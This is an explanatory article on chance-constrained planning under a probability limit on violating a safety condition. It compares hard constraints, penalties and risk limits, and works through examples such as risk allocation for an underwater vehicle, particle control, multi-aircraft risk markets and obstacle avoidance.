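# Planning under a stated limit on the probability of violating a safety condition

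## Three ways to treat a safety condition in planning

Chance-constrained planning, also known as risk-bounded planning, is automated planning under a user-set limit on the probability of violating some condition. The planner looks for the course of action that best meets its objective within that limit. Many of the applications are in robotics, aviation and spaceflight, where wind, sensor error and imperfect models make the result of an action uncertain. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) give the example of a small automated aircraft that has thirty minutes to carry a passenger from Provincetown, Massachusetts, to Bedford. A no-fly zone and a storm whose future position is uncertain lie on the way, and the passenger accepts a probability of at most 0.001% of entering either.

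A simpler planner could reject every route that might enter the storm, or it could assign a penalty to entering and weigh that penalty against time and fuel. These two treatments and a limit on the probability of entering can each lead to a different route through the same weather.

Strictly, a plan is a sequence of actions fixed before the start, while a policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, so a robot following it can react to what happens on the way. Researchers often use "plan" for both. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and a reward or cost for each step. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent, meaning the robot or program that acts,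 cannot see the state directly. It gets noisy observations and maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it may be in. A constrained MDP adds a second running total, such as damage or fuel, and allows only policies that keep that total's expected value under a threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways of writing a safety condition into such a model.

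### Conditions that no plan may break

An inviolable constraint is a condition that every admissible plan must satisfy with certainty. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) borrowed the idea from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, and asked how a real planner could obey a similar rule. They give the example of a program that is given the goal of bringing disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no copy on tape. Their strictest constraint, dont-disturb, forbids any action that makes a stated condition false.

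Under a dont-disturb constraint, the planner checks the effects of each action before adding it to the plan. If deleting a file would violate the constraint, the planner can archive the file first. If an action does harm only in some circumstances, the planner can prevent those circumstances. If neither approach works, it drops the action and searches for another way to reach the goal. If there is no other way, the program should refuse the order. Weld and Etzioni also define a weaker constraint, restore, which requires the agent to tidy up after itself unless doing so conflicts with a direct order.

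PDDL3, a version of the language used to state problems in planning competitions, has a similar device. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) describes an "always" constraint, which must hold in every state the plan passes through. For example, it can require that a fragile block never have anything on top of it. A plan that breaks the constraint is invalid, however good it is otherwise.

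This works in the world that Weld and Etzioni assume, where the agent knows the initial state completely, nothing changes unless the agent acts, and every action has a predictable effect. There, the agent can always refuse to act without disturbing anything. An aircraft already in the air can't stay safe by refusing to act, because gusts move it whatever it does. Weld and Etzioni list weakening their assumptions among their open problems.

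Uncertainty of this kind often makes zero risk unattainable. A planner can leave a safety margin between the path and the storm, which lengthens the flight, but as Ono and colleagues point out, there is usually some probability of a disturbance large enough to cross it. Their planner models errors with the normal distribution, which has no largest value. If the path runs three standard deviations from a boundary, the probability that the error carries the vehicle across at a given moment is about 0.13%. At five standard deviations it is about one in 3.5 million, and it never reaches zero at any distance. A constraint that must never be violated therefore rejects every path, however safe, and gives no guidance for choosing among them. Engineers can avoid this problem by assuming that no gust exceeds a certain strength and leaving a margin wider than such a gust could push the vehicle, but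 safety is then guaranteed only if the assumption holds.

### A price on violations

A penalty for violating the safety condition is added to the plan's other costs and rewards. PDDL3 supports penalties through what it calls preferences. Gerevini and Long give an example with three preferences, weighted 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the first and third scores 11, a plan that violates the last two scores 6, and the planner chooses the lower score. In an MDP, the penalty is a negative reward for reaching an unsafe state. If a plan has an expected reward R, a probability r of one violation, and a penalty P for that violation, its value is R − rP, so extra risk is acceptable whenever the increase in R is at least P times the increase in r.

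This approach is clearly right for some failures. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, describe a music fan who must fly to a concert the same day. A business jet will almost certainly arrive in time, while a cheap flight with a connection may not. Missing the concert costs no more than the ticket, so the cheap flight can be the sensible choice. Their other example is an ascent of Mount Everest, where the climbers assign an infinite penalty to death. Every route carries some chance of death, so every route has an infinite expected penalty, and the climbers cannot use expected penalties to choose between routes.

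For such cases Kolobov and colleagues propose a lexicographic criterion. The planner finds the policies with the highest probability of reaching the summit, then chooses the one with the lowest cost among them. Applied to safety, the criterion minimizes the probability of violation and uses reward only to break ties. Success has to be defined with care, because climbers who sought only the lowest chance of death would stay at home if they could.

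Kolobov and colleagues prove that for any given problem of the kind they study, there is a finite penalty above which the two methods yield the same optimal policies. A policy with less than the best possible chance of success incurs the penalty more often, and a large enough penalty outweighs any saving elsewhere. Below that threshold, the optimal policies may differ. In their example, one action costs 1 and fails half the time, and another costs 3 and never fails. At a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so minimizing expected cost does not favor the action that never fails.

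They know of no principled way to find the threshold in advance, but they think it is usually easy to guess. On 21 competition problems, their guess of 500 gave a policy that was optimal by both criteria, and solving the penalty version was at least ten times faster.

### A limit on the probability

A chance constraint requires that

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \Delta$$

where Δ, the risk limit, is a number such as 0.01. Among the plans that meet it, the planner picks the one with the highest reward or lowest cost. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, call such constraints a compromise with the demand that a condition hold for every possible value of the uncertain data, which may cost too much or be impossible.

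Suppose a planner has three plans to choose from. Plan A has a 0.1% risk of violation and a reward of 10, plan B has a 0.8% risk and a reward of 14, and plan C has a 5% risk and a reward of 15. The last three columns show R − rP, the reward minus the risk times the penalty, at penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000.

| Plan | Risk | Reward | Value, penalty 10 | Value, penalty 100 | Value, penalty 1,000 |
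|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 10 | 9.99 | 9.9 | 9 |
| B | 0.8% | 14 | 13.92 | 13.2 | 6 |
| C | 5% | 15 | 14.5 | 10 | −35 |

An inviolable constraint rules out all three options. Lexicographic priority selects A, which has 0.7 percentage points less risk than B but earns 4 fewer units of reward, and it would still select A if B earned a million units. A limit of 1% rules out C and selects B, which earns more than A. The penalties select C, B and A, respectively.

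Any penalty between about 24 and 571 leads to B, the same choice as the 1% limit. But finding that range requires knowing the risks and rewards of the available plans, and the range changes when they do. If C's reward rises from 15 to 25, a planner with a penalty of 100 switches to C and runs a 5% risk, while a planner with a 1% limit stays with B. This is why Ono and colleagues object that a large negative reward cannot guarantee a bound on the probability of violation. By Kolobov's theorem, a penalty above the threshold ensures the lowest risk available, but that risk may still be higher than the user will accept.

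One drawback of the limit is that additional safety below Δ doesn't affect which plan is chosen. If B earned 10.01 instead of 14, the planner would still choose it over A under the 1% limit, despite eight times the risk for a gain of only 0.01. The limit can also rule out every plan, as with the inviolable constraint, which would happen here if the user tightened it to 0.05%.

### One step or the whole mission

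A limit of 1% can apply to each step of a mission or to the mission as a whole, and a per-step limit can allow a much higher risk over the whole mission. If a vehicle makes 100 moves, each with an independent 1% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the moves were not independent and a single hidden fault decided the outcome of all 100, the chance would be 1%. In general, the probability of a violation during the mission is at least that of the riskiest step and at most the sum over all steps.

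An individual chance constraint limits the probability of one violation, for example at one particular step. A joint chance constraint sets a single limit on the probability that any of several violations occurs:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe at step } 1 \text{ or step } 2 \text{ or} \dots \text{or step } T) \le \Delta$$

The joint form is usually what a user means by the safety of a mission, but it is harder to compute with. Since the sum of the violation probabilities at each step is never less than the joint probability, a planner can keep the joint probability within Δ by dividing Δ among the steps, which is called risk allocation. Wachi and colleagues describe a related shortcut that replaces the probability of a violation with the expected number of unsafe steps. Every run that violates the condition contains at least one unsafe step, so this expected number is never less than the probability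 of a violation.

This shortcut turns the problem into a constrained MDP, which limits the expected number of unsafe steps rather than the probability of a violation. In a 100-step mission, one policy might be safe throughout 99% of runs and unsafe for all 100 steps in the other 1%, while a second policy is unsafe for exactly one step in every run. Both average one unsafe step per run, so a constrained MDP with a threshold of 1 allows both, although the probability of a violation is 1% under the first and 100% under the second. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 guarantees a violation probability of at most 1%, but it also rules out the first policy, which already met that limit. A policy whose violations also last all 100 steps could have them in at most 0.01% of runs, a hundredth of the risk the user was willing to take. Researchers call such a gap between the stated limit and the actual risk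 conservatism.

A constrained MDP can guarantee a strict bound on the probability of violation, as the threshold of 0.01 does, so Ono and colleagues are too sweeping when they write that it cannot. If the run ends at the first violation, as it may when a vehicle crashes, the number of unsafe steps is either zero or one, and its average is exactly the probability of violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) states more carefully that a suitable cost can imply the probability limit, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. Its method for training robot controllers accepts both kinds of constraint.

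### From heating oil to robot planning

The chance constraint comes from a scheduling problem at Standard Oil of New Jersey. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, studied how to schedule heating oil production when the weather, and therefore demand, was uncertain. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recalled that the team had first modelled the problem as a game against nature, planning for the worst weather that the rules of the game allowed. This model assumed a "clairvoyant malevolence" that seemed inappropriate for weather.

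The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some possible winters would have made that impossible. The team found that the company had run short several times, and that relieving the shortages had taken extraordinary measures outside its control. The team wanted to state a policy that held "almost all, but not all, the time", so they specified a required probability of meeting demand.

Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, turned the idea into a general method for planning over time. They sought decision rules, which can respond to events as they unfold and so correspond to what are now called policies. Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, restricted the joint probability of several random events. Nemirovski and Shapiro credit András Prékopa and these earlier researchers with introducing the subject.

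*An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, 1994; journal version 1995) presented BURIDAN, an early planner of this type in artificial intelligence. Earlier planners mostly sought a plan that provably reached the goal, whereas BURIDAN searches for one whose probability of success is at least a number the user supplies. In the paper's worked example, a robot must pick up a block with a probability of success of at least 0.9. Its gripper is dry with probability 0.7, and it succeeds 95% of the time when dry and 50% when wet. Simply reaching for the block therefore works with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815, which is too low. BURIDAN then adds a drying step, which works 80% of the time and raises the chance of a dry gripper to 0.94. The new plan succeeds with probability 0.923, and the search ends because BURIDAN accepts any plan that meets the threshold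 and has no reward to maximise.

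## An underwater vehicle near the seafloor: dividing a risk limit among steps

The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute in California has an unmanned underwater vehicle called Dorado, which maps the seafloor on missions of up to 20 hours without human supervision. It can map in finer detail close to the bottom, but tides and currents push it off its planned depth, and it could be lost in a collision. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, planned a dive for this vehicle under a limit on the probability of a collision. They preferred a limit to a penalty for collisions because it is hard to weigh the value of a scientific discovery against the loss of the vehicle.

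Ono and Williams divided a 100-second dive into 20 steps of five seconds. The vehicle moves forward at a constant 3 knots, so the planner chooses only its depth. At every step, a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 10 meters shifts that depth. The planner looks for the path with the lowest average altitude that has at most a 5% probability of hitting the seafloor at one or more of the 20 steps. Ono and Williams used a model of a real vehicle and real depth data from Monterey Bay, but only simulated the dive.

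The limit is hard to check because it covers all 20 steps together. To check one candidate path exactly, the planner would have to compute the probability that 20 related depths are all safe. This is a 20-dimensional integral with no simple formula, and the planner would have to compute it again for every other candidate. A limit on one step is much easier to check because it involves only one uncertain depth. Ono and Williams therefore replaced the limit for the whole dive with a separate limit for each step.

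### The racing car

Ono and Williams explain how to choose the separate limits with the example of a racing driver who wants to finish as fast as possible with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall at a corner shortens the path, but doing so on a straight saves no time. A good driver therefore varies the safety margin around the track, staying well away from the walls on the straight to leave more of the 0.1% for cutting close at the corner.

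This is the idea behind risk allocation. The planner divides the risk limit among the steps, allowing more risk where it improves the plan most. If the user instead set the same fixed limit for every moment of the race, the driver would have to be as careful at the corner as on the straight.

### From one limit to twenty margins

The division rests on the rule that the joint probability of a violation is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, which is known as Boole's inequality or the union bound. If the planner keeps the probability of a collision at each step t within a share δₜ of the limit Δ, then

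$$\Pr(\text{collision at any step}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(\text{collision at step } t) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t \le \Delta.$$

The dive as a whole therefore meets the limit, whether or not collisions at different steps are independent.

The planner then turns each share into a distance. If the error in the vehicle's depth at step t follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σₜ, the probability of a collision at that step is at most δₜ exactly when the planned altitude is at least

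$$m_t = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma_t\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(1 - 2\delta_t).$$

Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which gives probabilities for the normal distribution. The downward error exceeds the margin mₜ with probability δₜ.

Dividing 5% equally among 20 steps gives each step 0.25%. For an error with a standard deviation of 10 meters, this share requires a margin of 28 meters. A share of 2% requires 20.5 meters, so eight times the risk lets the vehicle go 7.5 meters lower. (In the simulated dive, errors from earlier steps carry over into later ones, so σₜ and the margins vary along the path.)

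With these numbers, an unequal division can help. Suppose the path crosses the top of an underwater hill in a single step. The vehicle can't dive or climb fast enough to follow the slopes on either side, so it passes well above them, and only the margin at the top constrains its path. The planner can assign 2% to the step at the top and spread the remaining 3% over the other 19 steps, about 0.16% each. The margin at the top shrinks by 7.5 meters, while the other margins grow by only 1.5 meters, where the vehicle already has more clearance than it needs.

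Once the planner has fixed the shares, the remaining problem involves no probabilities. The planner raises the seafloor on its map by the margin at each step and looks for the best path above the raised seafloor. Ordinary planning methods can do this, including linear programming, which optimizes a linear objective under linear constraints.

The guarantee depends on the error model. If the true standard deviation were 12 meters instead of 10, a margin of 28 meters would allow a collision probability of about 1% at that step, nearly four times that step's share of the risk limit.

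### Moving unused risk

Ono and Williams called their method for choosing the shares Iterative Risk Allocation. It works as follows:

1. Give every step an equal share of the limit, Δ/T. For the dive this is 0.25%.
2. Calculate the margins from the shares and find the best path that respects them.
3. Find the steps at which the path touches the edge of the margin. Their constraints are active, and the actual risk there equals the share. At the other steps the constraints are inactive: the path runs higher than it must, and the actual risk is smaller than the share.
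4. At each inactive step, lower the share towards the actual risk. The new share is α times the old share plus (1 − α) times the actual risk, where α is a number between 0 and 1. Ono and Williams used 0.3 for the dive.
5. Add up all the shares, subtract the total from Δ, and divide what is left equally among the active steps.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new shares, and stop when the plan no longer improves by more than a small amount.

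Suppose that in the first round the path touches the 28-meter margin at 5 steps and runs 35 meters above the seafloor at the other 15. An error of 35 meters or more has a probability of 0.023%, so each of these 15 inactive steps can give up part of its 0.25% share, which falls to 0.091%. This releases about 2.4 percentage points, which are divided equally among the 5 active steps. Each active step's share rises to 0.73%, and its margin falls to 24.4 meters. The margin at the inactive steps grows to 31.2 meters, which the path still satisfies at 35 meters above the seafloor.

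The old path therefore remains available in the next round, along with lower paths that the old margins ruled out. Ono and Williams used this reasoning to prove that the plan never gets worse from one round to the next.

The method can miss the best possible division of risk. It only moves risk that the current path leaves unused, so if the path touches the margin at every step, there is none to move and the algorithm stops. But low altitude might be worth ten times as much at one step as at another, and moving risk between the two would then still lower the total cost.

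Later in 2008, Ono and Williams showed in *Iterative Risk Allocation* that choosing the shares is a convex optimization problem if the vehicle's motion is linear, its errors are normally distributed, the cost is convex, the safe region has no obstacles inside it, and the risk limit is at most 50%. The best division is then easy to find, because any division that no small change can improve is the best one overall. They compared their algorithm with two versions of the subgradient method, a standard technique, on 237 randomly generated examples. Iterative Risk Allocation reached an average cost of 0.0906 in a third of a second. The two versions of the subgradient method took 26 and 31 seconds to run 300 rounds, and reached 0.0978 and 0.0957. Iterative Risk Allocation did worse in a few examples, but always by less than 0.01.

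Blackmore and Ono published a method in 2009 that needs no rounds. As Ono and colleagues describe it, the planner solves for the shares and the vehicle's commands together in a single convex problem. This is possible because each additional unit of risk narrows the margin by less than the one before. The solution is the best plan that any division of the limit allows, whereas Iterative Risk Allocation can stop before reaching that plan.

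This approach works for the dive, even though the seafloor is jagged, because the forward speed is fixed. The vehicle's horizontal position at each step is therefore known in advance, and the seafloor there only sets a minimum height. An obstacle that a vehicle can pass on either side makes the problem non-convex. The p-Sulu planner of Ono and colleagues handles such obstacles by also searching over which side to pass on.

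### Results of the simulated dive

Ono and Williams compared risk allocation with two earlier methods, ellipsoidal relaxation and particle control. They measured each plan's actual risk by simulating the plan 100,000 times with the same error model the planner used. The objective value is based on the average planned altitude, so lower is better.

| Method | Actual risk (limit 5%) | Cost | Computing time |
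|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | under 0.001% | 99.3 | 1.9 s |
| Risk allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 | 4.1 s |
| Particle control | 8.5% | 51.1 | 481 s |

Ellipsoidal relaxation treats the vehicle's 20 depths as one point in 20-dimensional space. It draws an ellipsoid around the planned point, large enough to contain the actual one with 95% probability, and requires every point inside to be safe. With 20 independent errors, the ellipsoid must extend 5.6 standard deviations in each direction, so a standard deviation of 10 meters requires a margin of 56 meters. Much of that margin is unnecessary because the method counts any departure from the ellipsoid as a failure, even when the vehicle drifts upward, away from the seafloor.

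The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from moving risk between steps. Boole's inequality with equal shares already cuts the margin in this illustration from 56 to 28 meters, and Ono and Williams did not report the cost of dividing the risk equally for the dive.

Particle control applies the limit to whole paths instead of dividing it among steps. *A Probabilistic Particle-Control Approximation of Chance-Constrained Stochastic Predictive Control* (Blackmore, Ono and colleagues, 2010) describes the method in full. The planner draws random disturbance sequences, called particles. If the vehicle's motion is linear, the planner can calculate the path the vehicle would follow under each particle for any set of commands. It gives a particle the value 0 if the whole path is safe and allows a value of 1 if it isn't, then looks for the commands that minimize its objective function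 while keeping the average of these values at or below Δ. With the 20 particles that Ono and Williams used and a limit of 5%, the vehicle may hit the seafloor under at most one particle.

The resulting plan exceeded the limit, with an actual risk of 8.5%. The planner had fitted the path to 20 particular disturbance sequences, and a path that narrowly avoids the seafloor in 19 of them may hit it more often under new sequences. The calculation also took almost five times as long as the dive.

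More particles bring the actual risk closer to the limit. Blackmore and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Boeing 747 that had to change altitude in heavy turbulence, with a limit of 10% on the probability of leaving a permitted band of altitudes. They made 40 plans with 200 particles each. The actual risk averaged 10.7%, slightly over the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. The actual risk can also be below the limit, as it was on the 237 random problems, where particle control had an average risk of 2.8% against a limit of 5%.

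Particle control has the advantage of working with any error distribution the planner can sample, including that of the turbulence in the aircraft test, which was far from a normal distribution. It can also account for faults such as failing brakes. A rare fault might not appear in any of the samples, and the plan would then make no allowance for it. Blackmore and colleagues solve this by sampling faults more often than they occur and giving those samples less weight.

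Ono and Williams argue that the lowest possible cost for the dive must lie between 51.1, the cost of the particle-control plan, which broke the limit, and 55.2. Their own plan would then be within 10% of the best. This is plausible but doesn't strictly follow. The particle-control plan was not necessarily the best plan with a risk of 8.5%, so a plan that met the 5% limit could in principle have cost less than 51.1.

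### Why part of the limit goes unused

The risk-allocation plan had an actual risk of 3.7%, below the 5% the user would have accepted. Some of this conservatism comes from Boole's inequality, which adds up the risks at each step and so counts a run twice if it has collisions at two steps. The size of this effect depends on how collisions at different steps are related, and Ono and colleagues work out three cases.

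If a collision at one step rules out a collision at any other, the sum of the probabilities is exact and the planner can use the whole limit. If collisions at different steps are independent, the actual risk is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \delta_t),$$

which falls short of Δ by an amount of order Δ². For a limit of 1%, the actual risk is at least 0.995%. The gap is largest when the collisions all coincide, so that a vehicle which hits the seafloor at one step hits it at all of them. With N equal shares, the actual risk is then only Δ/N, and the unused part is (N − 1)/N of the limit. In a 20-step dive with a limit of 5%, the actual risk would be 0.25%.

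Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be closer to the first case than to the last. For example, a vehicle can't hit two separate obstacles at once, and a collision at one step usually doesn't imply a collision at another. The dive fits this expectation only loosely. Its actual risk was 3.7%, which left considerably more of the limit unused than the 4.9% that independent collisions with equal shares would have given. This is probably because errors carry over between steps, so a vehicle that is too deep at one moment tends to be too deep five seconds later.

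For the same reason, shorter steps require larger margins. If the planner divided the same 100 seconds into 2,000 steps, each step's equal share of the risk limit would be 0.0025%, and the margin for a 10-meter error would grow from 28 to 41 meters, although the vehicle and the sea had not changed. Longer steps avoid this, but the planner checks for collisions only at each step, so it may miss a ridge between two of them.

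Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2019) developed another approximation for normally distributed errors. Like Boole's inequality, it always keeps the plan within the limit, but it was less conservative in two control examples.

### Correcting errors along the way

The simulated vehicle followed a fixed sequence of commands. It did not respond when a current pushed it off course, so the planner had to leave room for errors to build up. A feedback rule reduces this problem. In the planner of Ono and colleagues, the command at each step is

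$$u_t = \bar{u}_t + K_t (x_t - \bar{x}_t),$$

where ūₜ is the planned command, xₜ − x̄ₜ is the difference between the vehicle's actual and planned state, and the matrix Kₜ determines how strongly the vehicle corrects that difference. A good choice of Kₜ keeps the errors from growing, so the same share of risk requires a narrower margin.

Feedback adds another way for the plan to fail. After a large disturbance, the feedback rule may require more from a motor or rudder than it can deliver, and the errors then no longer follow the normal distribution on which the margins depend. Ono and colleagues treat this as another event and give it its own share of the risk limit. The shares for collisions and overloaded controls must add up to no more than Δ.

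Ono and colleagues choose the matrix Kₜ before they divide the risk. In *On Feedback Design and Risk Allocation in Chance Constrained Control* (2011), Vitus and Tomlin optimized both. This is harder because the margin is the product of two unknowns. The feedback determines the standard deviation of the error, and the risk share determines how many standard deviations the margin must cover. They therefore alternated, finding the best feedback for fixed shares and then the best shares for fixed feedback. Each half is a convex problem, but the alternation is not guaranteed to end at the best combination.

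In the example, a robot can take an upper or a lower route to its target, with a risk limit of 15%. The lower route is better. With a standard feedback rule chosen in advance, the robot's vertical error was too large for the lower route, and the upper route had a cost of 0.184. Optimizing the feedback with ellipsoidal relaxation did not help, because the relaxation again forced the robot onto the upper route, at a cost of 0.186 and an actual risk of only 0.4%. Switching to the tighter bound from Boole's inequality, with equal shares of the risk, lowered the cost by 0.040 to 0.146, and optimizing the shares lowered it by another 0.030 to 0.116.

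Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, applied the same idea to a spacecraft that must stay within a cone-shaped line-of-sight region as it approaches another spacecraft. Covariance steering plans the spread of a vehicle's possible positions and velocities as well as its average path. The user can, for example, limit the spread on arrival. Earlier work had divided the risk equally among steps and constraints. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras instead alternated between running Iterative Risk Allocation and designing the controller. Their plans tended to leave a larger spread at the end while still meeting the limits, so the controller did not have to use effort to be more precise than the limits required.

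Researchers still use these tools for spacecraft guidance, especially with low-thrust engines, which push gently over long periods. *Robust Cislunar Low-Thrust Trajectory Optimization under Uncertainties via Sequential Covariance Steering* (2025) covers flights in the region between the Earth and the Moon, and *Robust Spacecraft Low-Thrust Trajectory Design* (2026) combines covariance steering with chance constraints. Kato, Shima and Kashima (2026) optimized commands and risk shares together for a hybrid car's powertrain. Their method does not require normally distributed errors, and it ensures a single best solution that changes smoothly as the problem changes.

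### Several vehicles under one limit

A risk limit can also cover a team. Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, consider two unmanned aircraft fighting a forest fire, one that drops water and one that observes. Both work better at low altitude, where the risk of a crash is higher, and the mission fails if either is lost. The operator accepts a 0.1% probability of failure for the whole mission.

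By Boole's inequality, the mission meets the limit if the two aircraft's shares add up to no more than 0.1%. A central planner could choose the shares and both flight paths together, but the calculation grows quickly with the number of aircraft. Ono and Williams instead set up a simulated market in which each aircraft buys risk. Let Jᵢ(Δᵢ) be the lowest cost that aircraft i can achieve with a share Δᵢ. At a price p per unit of risk, the aircraft picks the share that minimizes

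$$J_i(\Delta_i) + p\,\Delta_i.$$

If the aircraft's total demand for risk is more than 0.1%, the price goes up, and if it is less, the price goes down. Economists call this *tâtonnement*, French for "groping". It ends when total demand equals the limit. At that price, a little more risk would save every aircraft the same amount, so moving risk from one to another can't reduce the total cost. Ono and Williams proved this for convex costs and normally distributed errors. Each aircraft needs to share only its demand for risk at each price, not the details of its plan.

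The operator doesn't have to choose the penalty on risk, because it follows from the limit and from what the aircraft can gain by taking risk.

The simulation penalized altitude above the fire 100 times as heavily for the water tanker as for the observing aircraft. The tanker received 99.2% of the permitted risk and flew lower. It used almost all of its share in the two steps directly above the fire, then climbed as fast as it could. The total objective value was within 0.01% of a central planner's.

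Ono and Williams also timed the method on random problems. With two aircraft, the market took 6.4 seconds and the central planner 13.9. With eight, the market took 37.5 seconds and the central planner 318.5. In these runs, the market adjusted the price using Brent's method, a standard technique for finding where a function equals zero. When the price instead rose or fell in proportion to the gap between demand and supply, the market took 798 seconds with eight aircraft, longer than the central planner.

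The limit in this example applies to the mission as a whole, with no separate limit for either aircraft. The tanker's share of the risk was more than 100 times that of the other aircraft. That may be acceptable for unmanned aircraft, but Ono and Williams also mention crewed missions, where the loss of one person counts as failure. The optimal plan for such a mission could place nearly all the risk on one crew member. To prevent this, an operator would also have to set a limit for each person.

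## A vehicle passing an obstacle: a risk limit compared with a penalty

In the simulated dive, the seafloor set a minimum height at each step, so the planner only had to decide how close to it to go. A vehicle that meets an obstacle in open space must also choose which side to pass it on. Ono and colleagues tested their planner on this problem, then tried penalties in place of the risk limit on the same kind of map.

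The vehicle starts at one corner of a square map with sides of length 1 and has ten steps to reach the opposite corner. A square obstacle with sides of 0.6 lies at a random place inside the map and is large enough to always block the straight line between the two corners. At every step, a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.01 shifts the vehicle in each direction. The risk limit is 1% for the whole trip. The planner minimizes the total acceleration, which is roughly proportional to the fuel used.

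### Choosing a side

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The space around an obstacle isn't convex, because a point to the left of the obstacle and a point to the right are both safe, while the point halfway between them may be inside the obstacle. Averaging a path that passes above the obstacle with one that passes below can likewise give a path that goes through the obstacle. A method that improves a plan by small changes can therefore settle on the best path above the obstacle and never find a better one below.

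A vehicle is outside a rectangle if it is left of the left edge, right of the right edge, above the top or below the bottom. At each step, the planner picks one of these four conditions and keeps a safety margin from that edge, as it did from the seafloor. This rule is slightly stricter than necessary, since a vehicle that drifts across the line of the left edge may still be above the obstacle. But once the planner has picked an edge for every step, the remaining problem is convex, and the planner can optimize the path and the risk shares together.

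With ten steps and four edges, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to pick one edge for each step. The planner searches them using branch and bound. It first ignores the obstacle, then adds a condition for the first step, then one for the second, and so on. The minimum cost with only some of the conditions can't be higher than the minimum with all of them, so it is a lower bound for every plan further along that branch. The planner discards a branch if this bound is higher than the cost of a complete plan it has already found.

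Suppose the planner has found a path above the obstacle with an objective value of 0.70. On another branch, the lowest value for any path that meets the first three conditions is 0.72. None of the 4⁷ = 16,384 ways to complete that branch can have a value below 0.70, so the planner skips them all.

To calculate the bounds quickly, the planner gives each of the ten steps the whole risk limit. No real plan could do this, because with a limit of 1% the shares would add up to 10%, but it fixes every margin at its smallest possible value. That margin is 2.3 standard deviations, compared with 3.1 for an equal share of 0.1%. The optimal value is still a lower bound, and the problem is often a linear program, which a computer can solve very fast. The planner optimizes the shares only after it has picked an edge for all ten steps.

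The search finds the best plan that this approximation allows, whichever side of the obstacle the plan takes. But in tests with zero to three obstacles, computing time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles, and Ono and colleagues left the case of many obstacles to future work.

The best side on which to pass an obstacle can depend on the risk limit. In a simulated room, a vehicle could reach its goal through a narrow gap between an obstacle and the left wall, or take a detour to the right. With a limit of 10%, the planner chose the gap, at a cost of 1.21. With a limit of 1%, it chose the detour, which tripled the cost to 3.64. Lowering the limit to 0.1% raised the cost by only about 5%, to 3.84. The cost jumps at some limit between 10% and 1%, where the gap becomes too risky, so a user who picks a round number could get a plan with three times the cost because of a small difference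 in the limit.

### Results at a 1% limit

Ono and colleagues ran each method on 100 maps and estimated the risk of each plan from a million simulated trips.

| Method | Actual risk (limit 1%) | Cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized allocation | 0.95% | 0.672 | 25 s |
| Optimized allocation with feedback | 0.96% | 0.666 | 54.8 s |
| Fixed allocation | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.42 s |
| Particle control, 100 particles | 12.4% | 0.635 | 41.7 s |

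Fixed allocation divides the risk limit equally among the steps in advance. Its plans ran about one forty-fifth of the permitted risk, probably because much of the limit went to steps at which the vehicle was far from the obstacle. Optimizing the shares lowered the plan's cost on all 100 maps and the average cost by 7%, but it took 60 times as long. The vehicle also runs 43 times the risk for this modest saving, which makes sense only if the user is indifferent to any risk below 1%.

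Feedback lowered the cost on every map, by about 1% on average, and doubled the computing time.

Particle control, which plans for a random sample of disturbances (the particles), had the lowest cost because its plans broke the risk limit, with an average risk twelve times what the user allowed. In an earlier version of this comparison, in *Robust, Goal-directed Plan Execution with Bounded Risk* (Ono, 2012), particle control had a lower average risk of 3.5%, but 96 of its 100 plans still broke the limit. The saving from optimized allocation was also smaller in that version, at 4%. More particles would help, but a single map took 4,596 seconds with 300 particles, and the computer ran out of memory with 1,000.

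### The same problem with a penalty

For comparison, Ono and colleagues built a planner with no risk limit. It minimizes

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[N] + \sum_{t=1}^{10} \mathbb{E}[v_t^2],$$

where vₜ is the vehicle's speed at step t, N is the number of steps it spends inside the obstacle, and c is the penalty for each of those steps. The model is an MDP on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and the planner solves it by dynamic programming, working backward from the last step to find the best action in each cell. Ono and colleagues tried three penalties, each on 100 maps.

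| Penalty | Average path length | Lowest risk | Average risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.6% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 1.57 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 12% |

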